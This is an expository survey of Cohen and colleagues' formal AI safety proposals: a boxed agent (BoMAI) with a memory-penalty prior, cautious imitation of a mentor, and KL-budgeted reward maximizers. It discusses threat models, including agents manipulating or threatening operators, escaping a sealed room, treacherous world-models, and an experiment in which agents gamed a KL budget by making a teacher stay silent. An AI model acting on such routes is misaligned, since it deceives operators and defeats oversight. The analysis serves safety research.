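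Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and it writes observations and rewards on a third. It also has two work tapes for calculations, one with only $\ell$ cells and one of unlimited length. The machine can produce observations and rewards only during an episode, and it can move along the unlimited tape only between episodes.

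A machine can describe the true world within these limits. It simulates the room on the short tape, which can be long enough because the contents of a closed room have a finite number of possible arrangements. When the episode ends, the machine uses the unlimited tape to compute what the operator does outside, how the rest of the world has changed, and what the room will be like when the next episode begins. It loses no accuracy by waiting, because nothing outside can affect the room while the door is closed.

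The memory-cell model has to write down the last reward before the episode ends, but this reward depends on what the operator will do afterwards. During the episode, it must therefore forecast events in the outside world using only the short tape.

The prior penalizes the length of that tape. In the 2020 version of the paper, the weight of a world-model is proportional to $b^\ell$ times a factor that depends on the machine. The penalty $b$ is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller $b$ makes memory more expensive. With $b=0.1$, a model that needs ten more cells starts with one ten-billionth of the weight, if the machines' factors are equal. (The papers write β for this number, which has nothing to do with the pessimism level.)

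A Turing machine can also store information in its internal states, and doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell. In the 2021 journal version, Cohen and colleagues therefore count both. For a machine with $S$ states,

$$\mathrm{Space}(\nu)=\ell+\log_2 S,\qquad w(\nu)\ \propto\ \frac{b^{\,\mathrm{Space}(\nu)}}{S^2N_S},$$

where $N_S$ is the number of machines with $S$ states. Dividing by $N_S$ gives machines with equally many states equal shares. The prior also has finite entropy, which the theorem about the falling query probability requires.

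### Which world-models are benign

To prove that the penalty works, Cohen and colleagues must define the world-models they want the agent to avoid. A world-model only produces numbers, so they first need to connect those numbers to things in the world.

A feature is any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the state of the real world, such as the number the operator types or the content of a memory cell. A world-model models a feature if, whatever the agent does, the model's rewards have exactly the same probabilities as the feature would have in the real world. Maximizing reward in such a world-model then amounts to maximizing the feature in the real world.

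A world-model is benign if it models a feature whose value during an episode does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. For example, a world-model of the number the operator types is benign, but a world-model of the memory cell's content when the next episode begins is not, because the agent could change that content through the operator.

A benign world-model can be wrong. For example, the reward in a world-model might depend only on the average length of the words on the screen. An agent with this model would write badly, but would have no reason to influence anything outside the room. But a world-model that matches no feature of the real world counts as non-benign, even if nobody can say what harm it would do.

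In their definition, Cohen and colleagues take for granted that the real world has well-defined states. They say that making features mathematically precise would be an "enormous" project, though possible in principle.

### From memory to benign models

The proof depends on the Space Requirements Assumption. A world-model is $\varepsilon$-accurate if its forecasts of the whole future, given how the agent actually behaves, are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth in total variation distance. The assumption is that for small enough $\varepsilon$, every non-benign $\varepsilon$-accurate world-model uses more space than $\mu$, a perfectly accurate world-model. The intuition is that any sufficiently accurate model must simulate the room, and a non-benign one must also simulate part of the outside world.

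From this assumption Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem they call Eventual Benignity. If $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the most probable world-model at the start of episode $i$, then

$$\lim_{b\to0}P\big(\text{from some episode on, every }\hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\big)=1.$$

The proof combines the assumption with two facts about the most probable model. One is that it eventually becomes and stays $\varepsilon$-accurate with probability 1, by the convergence theorem of Hutter's that also underlies the pessimistic agent. The other is that for a small enough $b$, it will probably at some point stop using more space than $\mu$. From then on it cannot be non-benign, because the assumption would require it to use more space than $\mu$ after all. (The proof also takes for granted that nobody tampers with the computer that runs the agent.)

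To prove the second fact, Cohen and colleagues combine all the world-models that use more space than $\mu$ into a single weighted average, $\rho$. None of these models can be the most probable unless $\rho$ has at least as much weight as $\mu$. If $\mu$ is true, the probability that $\rho$ gives the history, divided by the probability that $\mu$ gives it, starts at 1 and does not rise on average. As with the share price in the pessimistic agent's theorem, the chance that this ratio ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$. The designers only need to choose $b$ small enough that $\mu$ starts with more than $c$ times the weight of $\rho$.

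Suppose the 2020 prior gives the machine for $\mu$ a factor of $2^{-20}$, and the factors of all machines add up to 1. Then the models that need at least one more cell than $\mu$ have a combined weight of about $2^{20}\,b$ times the weight of $\mu$. For a failure probability of 1%, $b$ must be at most about $0.01\times2^{-20}\approx9.5\times10^{-9}$.

Such a severe penalty makes the agent slow to learn. To make up for each additional cell, a world-model has to assign the history about 100 million times as much probability as its rival does, an advantage of about 27 bits. A realistic model of a human operator might need a billion more cells than a crude one, so the agent would favor the crude model until the realistic one had built up an advantage of 27 billion bits in predicting the history. BoMAI still eventually catches up with its mentor for any positive $b$, but a smaller $b$ gives a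 better chance of safety at the expense of a much longer wait. The designers also don't know the factor $2^{-20}$, so they cannot calculate how small $b$ must be.

### Memory use on a leaderboard

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence of a simpler claim, that modeling a larger environment takes more memory. They used OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for agents that learn from rewards, which had a public leaderboard. For each environment, they picked the agent that used the least memory from those that scored above the median and used a neural network. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the size of an environment by how many numbers describe its state. They left out environments in which the agent sees raw pixels, because the count is a poor measure of size there.

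The final set had ten environments, and memory use tended to increase with the size of the state. The narrowest network for Pendulum, whose state has three numbers, was 8 units wide. The narrowest for Cartpole, with four numbers, was 24 units wide; for LunarLander, with eight, it was 64; and for BipedalWalker, with 24, it was 400. MountainCarContinuous was an exception, since its state has only two numbers but it needed 20 units. BipedalWalkerHardcore has the same 24 numbers as the ordinary version but needed 1,600 units, so difficulty seems to matter as well as size.

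Cohen and colleagues say that this does not settle the matter and that they mainly wanted to show that the assumption is testable. The evidence is weak. Most of these networks choose actions or estimate their value, whereas the assumption concerns programs that forecast what will happen. The narrowest network on a leaderboard may also be much wider than necessary. And the environments are unrelated, while the assumption compares a room with the same room plus some of the outside world. Cohen and colleagues say the next step is to compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no data for this.

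In the forum discussion, David Krueger questioned a similar assumption about computing time in the draft. To predict what the operator will type, a world-model may have to simulate the operator's thoughts, including thoughts about what will happen outside after the episode. A non-benign model could reuse that work to forecast those events. Cohen replied that the reuse would not be perfect, because the operator will not think of everything outside that affects later episodes.

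This reply is less convincing for memory than for time, because a machine can reuse memory. The true model might need the most memory in the middle of an episode, while the operator is puzzling over a difficult answer. A non-benign model could reuse that memory at the end of the episode to forecast outside events without increasing its peak memory use. Nobody has shown that the assumption holds in such cases.

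### Before the limit

The theorem does not bound how long it takes until all the agent's world-models are benign, and a single dangerous episode before then could be a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons for optimism about this period. They expect the agent to learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The mentor can repeatedly demonstrate that the rewards stop. An agent that believes this has no use for outside power, even if it is wrong about many other things.

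But this lesson does not rule out the memory-cell model. In that model, the agent also gets no further rewards after the door opens, but someone can still change a reward it has already received. Only the memory penalty counts against this model.

One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* doubted that the theorem needed special treatment of memory. Whenever a false world-model leads the agent to tamper with the computer, the result differs from what the model predicted, so the model loses weight. The agent can therefore make only finitely many such attempts, and these don't affect a theorem about the limit. Cohen replied that the aim was a proof in which the agent's predictions about tampering become harmless without anyone testing them. The prior is designed for that, but the theorem's conclusion holds both for an agent that never tampers and for one that tampers a few times and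 then stops.

Cohen also considered letting the mentor run all the early episodes, but found that this cannot cover the whole dangerous period, because the agent's forecasts about its own plans become accurate only once it starts to follow them. Cohen hopes that at this stage the agent "has to be confused to be dangerous", and compares it to a self-driving car.

Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for describing an agent that would be dangerous without being confused. A short program can describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might work out that someone is using their universe as a world-model, predict the operator accurately until the agent trusts them, and then change their predictions to make the agent serve their own ends. Cohen replied that a program that predicts well and later betrays the agent should be slower or longer than one that only predicts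 well. Dai and others answered that a few more bits might be enough to specify a mind that invents better and better prediction methods by itself, whereas writing those methods into a program directly could take many bits.

Cohen put the chance that such beings would dominate the draft's prior at about one in five, and conceded that this was very high. Paul Christiano found a separate flaw in the prior. It penalized computing time but did not count the time spent writing the world-model's program. The program could therefore contain a table of precomputed predictions for a vast number of episodes, and the penalty would have had no effect for longer than anyone could run the agent. Cohen and his co-authors then replaced the prior twice, the second time with the memory penalty.

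The memory penalty makes the scenario less likely if simulating the beings and the room takes more memory than simulating the room alone. But the beings might find a more compact way of simulating the room. The Space Requirements Assumption rules this out only for world-models that are already very accurate, so it does not protect the agent early on.

### What the operator takes outside

Even in the limit, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent's answers are true. BoMAI has an incentive to convince the operator, and it gives correct answers only to the extent that the operator can recognize them. Dai gives the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency treatment. Even if the true answer is yes, the agent will say no, because otherwise the operator would leave and the agent would get no reward for the rest of the episode.

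Cohen accepts this limitation. The operator must be able to reward a task without leaving, which is possible for "give an answer that sounds plausible" but often not for "give the true answer". Cohen and colleagues suggest repeating the process, because operators learn from a research proposal that turns out to be wrong and are harder to fool next time. They can also use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a proposal. Dai objects that this argument would also be designed to convince rather than to be correct. The operators would need an argument against it, then another against that one, and might have to search an exponentially large tree of arguments by hand.

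A more powerful agent might manipulate the operator's mind instead of arguing. Dai thinks there is more than a 90% chance that, with long enough episodes and answers, hypnosis or something like it would be the best way to earn reward. Dai worries less about a trance than about the operator adopting a worldview that makes them generous with reward, then spreading that worldview outside the box. The agent would not have aimed to spread it, but the spread could still do lasting harm.

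Cohen argues that such an outcome is unlikely because surprising things tend to happen only when something is optimizing for them. If an operator did come out hypnotized, the designers could change the setup, for example by adding a second person who watches the operator and can end the episode. Dai replies that fixing one form of manipulation after another gives the agent more chances to find a catastrophic one.

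Another commenter argued that the agent is safe because its operator is easy to manipulate. As long as manipulating the operator is the easiest way to get the maximum reward, the agent has no reason to try something harder, such as breaking out of the box, so training operators to resist manipulation would make the agent more dangerous. Cohen disagreed because an agent in a secure box gains nothing from outside power, however hard its operator is to manipulate, so the dispute is about how secure the box is.

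The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues call this concern more serious than deception, because the agent doesn't care about the outside world and so would have no incentive to call off the damage. But the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, so they think the agent could hardly make a credible threat. This answer is good if the operator knows what the agent is trying to bring about, but weaker if the agent has already given the operator instructions that look harmless.

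### Two variants that aim for true answers

The 2021 version of the paper describes two variants meant to produce correct answers, not just convincing ones. The first builds on "AI safety via debate", a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two agents argue about a yes-or-no question in front of a human judge. One agent gets the reward if the judge decides yes, and the other gets it if the judge decides no. This is meant to make false answers harder to defend, because an equally capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

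In the original proposal, each debater has an incentive to gain power in the world and settle the debate in its own favor. Cohen and colleagues put both agents and the judge in a sealed room, and both agents lose if the door opens before the debate ends. This removes the incentive but leaves the judge open to manipulation. In the forum discussion, Dai imagines a debater who is about to lose and tells the judge to stop reading its opponent's messages because they are manipulative. A judge who refuses may be manipulated, but a judge who agrees lets any debater win by making the accusation. Cohen's answer assumes that exposing manipulation is easier than carrying it out, and Dai found no argument for this in the debate paper.

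The second variant has no reward. At the end of each episode the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a credence $q$, the probability that it will happen. The agent's score is

$$\log q\ \text{ if the event happens},\qquad \log(1-q)\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

If an event is going to happen and the agent's texts raise the operator's credence in it from 0.5 to 0.9, the score in natural logarithms rises from about −0.69 to −0.11. The agent therefore has an incentive to write texts that improve the operator's predictions.

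Nobody knows yet whether the event will happen, so the agent forecasts the outcome from a log of how earlier events turned out. By design, it treats future entries in this log as unaffected by its actions, so it has no incentive to cause events that would make the operator's predictions come true. The variant still needs the box, because outside it the agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

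This kind of scoring does not guarantee useful answers. Cohen said of an earlier version that, with the obvious scoring rule, the agent might tell the operator to predict that every proposed treatment will fail, because most do. If asked how to cure cancer, the agent might reply that the operator has more to learn about economics.

### How to seal a room

Cohen and colleagues also sketch a room that would block every known way of sending information. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded, in order, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic waves. The computer is built into the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but not touch the hardware. To type, the operator blocks laser beams that pass through the glass. If the pressure in either near-vacuum rises, the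 system erases the computer's memory and blows up the entire structure with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider the risk to the operator much smaller than the risks a coal miner or an astronaut takes, and they think a nation or a large company could afford the room.

The hardest part to isolate is the solid support that holds up the glass box, because vibrations can travel through it. The plan is to weaken the vibrations and mask whatever remains with random noise. Information could also escape by stranger routes, such as neutrinos. An operator blocks slightly more neutrinos than air does, so a good enough detector outside could in theory reveal where the operator is standing, but a typical person blocks only one neutrino every few years.

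A commenter on the forum called the design thorough but would still not trust it with a superintelligent AI, because the argument that nothing can get out relies on present-day physics, and such an agent might understand physics better than its designers. Cohen replied that a person and a computer with limited energy still very probably have no other way to send a signal. If anyone discovered a new way, the designers could shut the agent down or change the room.

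A leak would give the agent a way out and undermine the theorem, because the agent's actions could then affect the rewards of the same episode through the outside world. The perfectly accurate world-model $\mu$ would no longer be benign, so the Space Requirements Assumption would be false, since $\mu$ cannot use more space than itself. As the agent's world-model became more accurate, the agent would learn that outside power was worth having.

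## Cautious imitation of a mentor

The pessimistic agent and the boxed agent both maximize reward, so their designers have to prove that seizing the reward would not benefit the agent. An agent that only tries to imitate its mentor has no incentive to seize the reward, but it may misjudge what the mentor would do. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator that guards against this by treating its beliefs about the mentor, whom they call the demonstrator, pessimistically.

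Earlier theory of imitation assumed that the world restarts regularly, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash. Without restarts, one mistake can take an imitator into situations that its mentor would have avoided and therefore never demonstrated. The new imitator learns while it acts, with no separate training phase, and can always query its mentor.

### The lowest probability any model gives

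Like the earlier agents, the imitator keeps posterior weights for the policies its mentor might be following. It needs no world-model, because it does not have to predict the consequences of its actions. At each step it ranks the policies by weight and selects a top set:

$$\Pi_t^\alpha=\Big\{\pi_n:\ w(\pi_n\mid h_{<t})\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{m\le n}w(\pi_m\mid h_{<t})\Big\}.$$

Here $\pi_n$ is the policy with the $n$-th largest weight, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. A policy qualifies if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that policy and all policies ranked above it. At most $1/\alpha$ policies can qualify, and a smaller α makes the imitator more cautious.

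The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it, and it asks the mentor with the probability left over:

$$\pi^{i}(a\mid h_{<t})=\min_{\pi\in\Pi_t^\alpha}\pi(a\mid h_{<t}),\qquad \theta_t=1-\sum_a\pi^{i}(a\mid h_{<t}).$$

Suppose there are two actions, and the top set contains two policies. One policy gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives 0.5 and 0.5. The lowest probabilities are 0.5 for the first action and 0.3 for the second, which add up to 0.8. The imitator asks the mentor with the remaining probability, 0.2.

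If the first policy is the mentor's, the second action happens with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, including the times when the mentor chooses it. This is 1.2 times the mentor's probability. An imitator that averaged the two policies with equal weight would choose the second action with probability 0.4.

The imitator stops asking questions once only one policy remains in the top set. Suppose α is 0.1 and both policies start with equal weight. The second policy leaves the top set when its weight falls below 0.1. If the mentor follows the first policy, this takes roughly 27 answers on average, or about 130 steps with a question at one step in five. From then on the imitator acts without asking, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

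The imitator asks the mentor for help when its models disagree about what the mentor would do, whereas the pessimistic agent asks only if the mentor might achieve more than the agent's own plan guarantees. Because the imitator has no measure of value, it asks even if its models disagree only about equally good actions. If the models all agree that the mentor would toss a coin, the imitator tosses a coin itself instead of asking.

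The rule also limits what a treacherous model can do. Like the beings in Wei Dai's scenario for the boxed agent, a model of the mentor could gain weight through accurate predictions and then predict a harmful action. This can force the imitator to query the mentor, but if the mentor's true policy is in the top set and gives the action zero probability, the imitator also gives it zero probability. A 2021 forum post about the design, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presents this limit as the design's main attraction.

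### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the imitator with a simulated employee who recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The employee says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. The imitator must learn twelve such probabilities, so it has $3^{12}$ = 531,441 possible policies to consider.

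A client quits if some other set of preferences explains the recommendations more than 100 times as well as the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after one restaurant without a star. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator queried the mentor about 487 times per run and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation on three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator queried the mentor for about 4% of the recommendations.

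With α set to $10^{-14}$, the imitator included even very improbable models. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading model gave one recommendation a probability of 0.222. Another model, with about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight, gave it 0.111, so the imitator used the lower value.

### The bound on questions

The first theorem limits the questions over the imitator's whole lifetime:

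$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big]\ \le\ |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w(\pi^m)}+12\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $w(\pi^m)$ is the prior weight of the mentor's true policy. The query probability therefore goes to zero with probability 1, although the imitator may still ask infinitely often.

The proof starts with an easier problem, in which a learner sees every outcome. The posterior-weighted average of the top $n$ models has a bounded total squared error, and so does that of the top $n-1$. The two averages differ only by the $n$-th model, which has at least a share $\alpha$ of the weight, so its squared error is at most about $\alpha^{-2}$ times theirs. Summing the errors of up to $1/\alpha$ models gives a factor of $\alpha^{-3}$. The exponent on $\theta_t$ rises from two to three because the imitator sees the mentor's choice only when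 it asks, which it does with probability $\theta_t$.

The second theorem justifies relying on the top set by showing that, with probability at least $1-\alpha/w(\pi^m)$, the set contains the mentor's true policy at every step. This follows from the same bound on the probability of a large loss of weight that protects the pessimistic agent. To bring the probability in the theorem close to 1, the designers have to set α well below the prior weight $w(\pi^m)$, which they can only estimate. Setting α this way makes the first bound grow with the fourth power of $1/w(\pi^m)$.

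The bound is discouragingly large. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.5 for the truth and a 1% chance that the truth drops out of the top set, α is 0.005 and the bound is 960 million. In the restaurant example the bound is about $2\times10^{50}$, though the imitator asked the mentor fewer than 500 times. As with the pessimistic agent, letting the mentor act for a while at the start can raise the weight of the truth.

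A commenter on the forum post described a case in which the imitator cannot avoid asking many questions. The imitator considers $N$ equally probable policies, only one of them true, and faces $N$ decisions. At one decision, every false policy predicts the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single false policy disagrees with the rest. The imitator cannot tell which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask at all of them, and the number of questions grows in proportion to $1/w(\pi^m)$.

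Cohen replied that the proven bound is even worse than that, but considered the case preposterous in the real world because most false models make mistakes early, and each round of mistakes can remove a large fraction of them. Only treacherous models would delay their mistakes until different times. Another commenter sketched a rule for mentors who never randomize. If treacherous models have a combined prior weight of at most ε and the true model has a prior weight of at least δ, about $\log(1/\varepsilon)+\varepsilon/\delta$ questions are enough. But one participant saw a significant chance that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more.

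### Unlikely events stay unlikely

The safety theorem concerns any event $B$ that is definable by the first $t$ actions and observations. Let $p$ be its probability if the mentor acts the whole time, and let $D$ be the event that $B$ happens while the true policy has always been in the top set. Then

$$P^{\text{imitator}}(D)\ \le\ \frac{t^2 s_\alpha}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2s_\alpha}{27\,p}-3\log\log\Big(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s_\alpha^{1/3}}{3\,p^{1/3}}\Big)\right)^{3}},$$

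where $s_\alpha$ is the right-hand side of the query bound. As $p$ goes to zero, so does the bound, though only as fast as a power of a logarithm. The probability of $B$ itself can be higher than this by at most $\alpha/w(\pi^m)$.

The theorem also requires fairness, meaning that neither the world nor the mentor reacts to who chose an action. A client who resents automated recommendations would violate this assumption, and so would a mentor who grows careless because the imitator chooses most of the actions.

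The proof generalizes the factor of 1.2 from the earlier example. While the true policy is in the top set, the probability that the imitator takes an action without querying is at most the mentor's probability of that action. Including actions the mentor takes when queried raises the bound to $1+\theta_t$ times the mentor's probability. These factors multiply over a history. If the query probabilities along a history add up to 5, that history is at most $e^5\approx148$ times as likely as it would be under the mentor.

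The final formula is much weaker than this because it has to allow for rare histories in which the imitator queries the mentor far more than expected. In the example with a query bound of 960 million, the formula guarantees that an event over 1,000 steps has a probability below 1% under the imitator only if its probability under the mentor is below about $10^{-199{,}000}$. The proof contains a better bound for short histories. No factor can exceed 2, so over 1,000 steps a probability below $10^{-303}$ under the mentor is enough. Both thresholds are too small to be useful for realistic risks. Still, Cohen and colleagues knew of no earlier guarantee for imitation in a world that never restarts.

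Unlike the pessimistic agent's safety theorem, the imitator's guarantee does not require the event to be unprecedented or simple to describe. It also covers long patterns of behavior, such as fifty heads in a row. If the mentor acts by flipping a fair coin, the pessimistic agent may still produce such a run deliberately, but an imitator has no reason to, and its choices approach fair coin flips as it learns.

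### Keeping a reward maximizer close to an imitator

An imitator can also restrain a reward maximizer. The designers let the agent seek reward but penalize or limit its KL divergence from a "base policy" that predicts what people would do. KL divergence, used earlier to measure how far beliefs shift, here measures how strongly the agent's actions indicate that the agent, rather than the base policy, chose them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that all leading language models were trained this way. Some developers have since left out the penalty, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

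The restraint can fail because the base policy only approximates the people it imitates. Training keeps the imitator from ruling out things that a person does, but doesn't make it rule out everything the person would never do. Suppose a trusted person would never press a certain button, but the imitator, which has never seen the button, gives pressing it a probability of 1/1000. An agent that always presses it has a divergence of about 10 bits from the imitator, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

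The main theorem shows how cheaply an agent can exploit this. The base policy is a Bayesian imitator with a universal prior, and ξ is the mixture that predicts both actions and observations. The agent maximizes a utility function $U_m$ over histories of $m$ steps, such as the sum of its rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $E$ be an event that occurs for the first time at step $t$. Then for every target value $v$ below the best achievable value, some policy π achieves more than $v$ from that point on and satisfies

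$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\ <\ \frac{d+K(U_m)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h_{<t})\big)}{\log 2}.$$

$K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for each item, and $d$ is a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy and applies Bayes' rule. The divergence covers all remaining steps up to $m$. The proof shows that the numerator, Δ, is itself an upper bound on the divergence in bits, which is a slightly stronger result than the theorem.

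The last of the four terms, and the hardest to interpret, is the number of bits needed to write down the product of the target value $v$ and the probability that ξ gave to the history so far. The search program needs this product as its stopping point, but one can choose $v$ to make the product simple. Suppose the history has a probability of about $2^{-1000000}$. Writing down the exponent takes about 30 bits, and ten more bits bring $v$ to within about 0.2% of the best value, so even a long history adds little to this term.

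The proof resembles the pessimistic agent's safety proof, except that the rival model that the data can't rule out can allow a reward maximizer to pursue reward, instead of making a planner cautious. For every model of the mentor, there is a variant that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then switches to the near-optimal policy. The switch adds at most $\Delta$ bits to the program, so the variant has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. No data from before $E$ can change that ratio. When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore assigns at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of its belief to mentors who start maximizing reward at that point.

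If Δ is 100 bits, the agent can diverge from the base policy by at most 100 bits in total over its remaining life. Over a million actions, that averages 0.0001 bits per action, which would look like near-perfect imitation. The agent can also imitate the base policy exactly until something simple and new happens, and still have all 100 bits to use then.

More training data hardly improves the bound. It affects the bound mainly through $K(E)$, since more experience leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. But reaching a step whose number has a short description is itself a new and simple event. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

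The conclusion that the near-optimal policy is harmful requires assuming, in addition to the theorem, that the agent can seize control of its reward and that no safe policy would earn as much. If both are true, the designers need a budget too small for a takeover, but the theorem gives only an upper limit on the budget a takeover would require.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would not help. Such a limit restricts how much probability the agent can shift from one course of action to another, but not which actions receive it. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could give 1% probability to a catastrophe that the base policy rules out, whereas under a KL limit, an action that is impossible for the base policy stays impossible. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions ever become more likely, even if the base policy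 is a perfect copy of the mentor.

### The teacher who says nothing

To test whether real systems have the same weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy. After each student reply, a second model rated how positive the reply sounded, and the agent received that rating, between 0 and 1, as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

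The agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The usual method, a constant penalty per token, had failed because the agent either ignored the penalty once it found a high-reward strategy or never learned anything. The researchers trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to collect much less reward than the others.

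The agents learned to make the teacher say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and more exchanges fit when each one is short. The agents used much of their budget early to establish the pattern of silence. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern used little of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewards.

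A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats away from the people whose writing the model had learned to predict.

Retraining the agents on conversations twice as long, with the same total budget, halved the average divergence per token, but empty responses became more frequent with the 20-nat budget and stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat one. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of pairs and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

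The experiment supports only part of the theory. A predictive model did give a simple pattern that people rarely follow enough probability for a reward maximizer to adopt it. But Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator, and no unprecedented event triggered the change. Silence is also simple regardless of reward, while the theorem concerns behavior that has a short description because it maximizes reward. The experiment did not test whether a language model gives that kind of behavior enough probability.

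### A base policy that may decline to act

The same paper proposes using the cautious imitator as the base policy instead. While the true policy is in the top set, the cautious imitator gives no action more probability than the mentor does. Any agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the mentor:

$$\{\pi:\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\le b\}\ \subseteq\ \{\pi:\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)\le b\},$$

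where $\nu_\alpha$ is the cautious imitator, μ here stands for the mentor's true policy, and $b$ is the budget. In the example with two actions, an agent that always takes the first one pays 1 bit per step relative to the cautious imitator. Relative to a mentor who takes it with probability 0.7, it would pay only 0.51 bits.

But the cautious imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1. In the example they add up to 0.8, so an agent that always acts incurs a penalty of at least 0.32 bits per step. If the models disagree completely, every action has probability zero and the penalty is infinite. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act and, ideally, ask a person instead. They assign zero utility to any history that ends this way, which encourages the agent to act when it can. They describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything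 I mightn't do".

The bound on questions applies to the imitator acting by itself, and Cohen and colleagues do not extend the proof to a reward maximizer that uses the imitator as a base policy. Such an agent may steer towards situations that the mentor rarely encounters, where the models' predictions differ more.

No one knows how to approximate the cautious imitator well with a large language model. An obvious substitute is an ensemble, a group of separately trained models. In 2019 Menda and colleagues found that an imitator was more robust if it deferred to its mentor when the models in its ensemble disagreed, though their result was for a world that restarts. Cohen and colleagues would not rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there were strong reasons to think it covered every relevant hypothesis.

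*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that runs on existing models. It picks one of $k$ models at random, draws an answer from it, and then accepts or rejects the answer. The probability of accepting is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give the answer, divided by the average of all $k$ probabilities. If the method rejects $R$ answers in a row, it abstains. The risk of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. With $s=1$ and $R=1$, this is exactly the cautious imitator's rule. In the earlier example, it would choose the two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 and abstain with probability 0.2. The main obstacle is that even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long answer, so the method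 may abstain most of the time.

### What imitation gains and gives up

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. They answer several objections, including David Krueger's point that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule from its data. They reply that people don't act optimally if that means taking over the world to be sure of success. They add that a model that switched from human to optimal behavior only in special contexts would be a cumbersome explanation of the data.

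This is compatible with the theorem about KL budgets, in which a Bayesian imitator reserves some belief for such a switch, because an imitator and a reward maximizer use that belief differently. If the switch takes 100 bits, the theorem guarantees it a weight of only about $10^{-30}$, and an imitator that just samples its actions would almost never act on a weight that small. A reward maximizer looks for the most rewarding behavior its KL budget allows, so it can make the switch certain by using 100 bits of that budget.

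Pure imitation gives up the chance to do better than the mentor. In the long run, an imitator of the coin-flipping mentor earns only as much reward as the mentor, whereas the pessimistic reward maximizer provably earns more. In the forum thread *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. People can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps to it.

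A reward maximizer with a KL budget lies between the two. With 20 bits, it could do as well as someone who picks the best of a million attempts by the mentor. Cohen and colleagues expect this approach to reach "decently-superhuman" performance, but not the best possible. The same budget also creates risk, even with a perfect model of the mentor, because the agent could make an event certain that the mentor would cause once in a million times. If the mentor's probability were $2^{-100}$, the agent could still raise it to about 21%. The budget completely rules out only events that the mentor would never cause.

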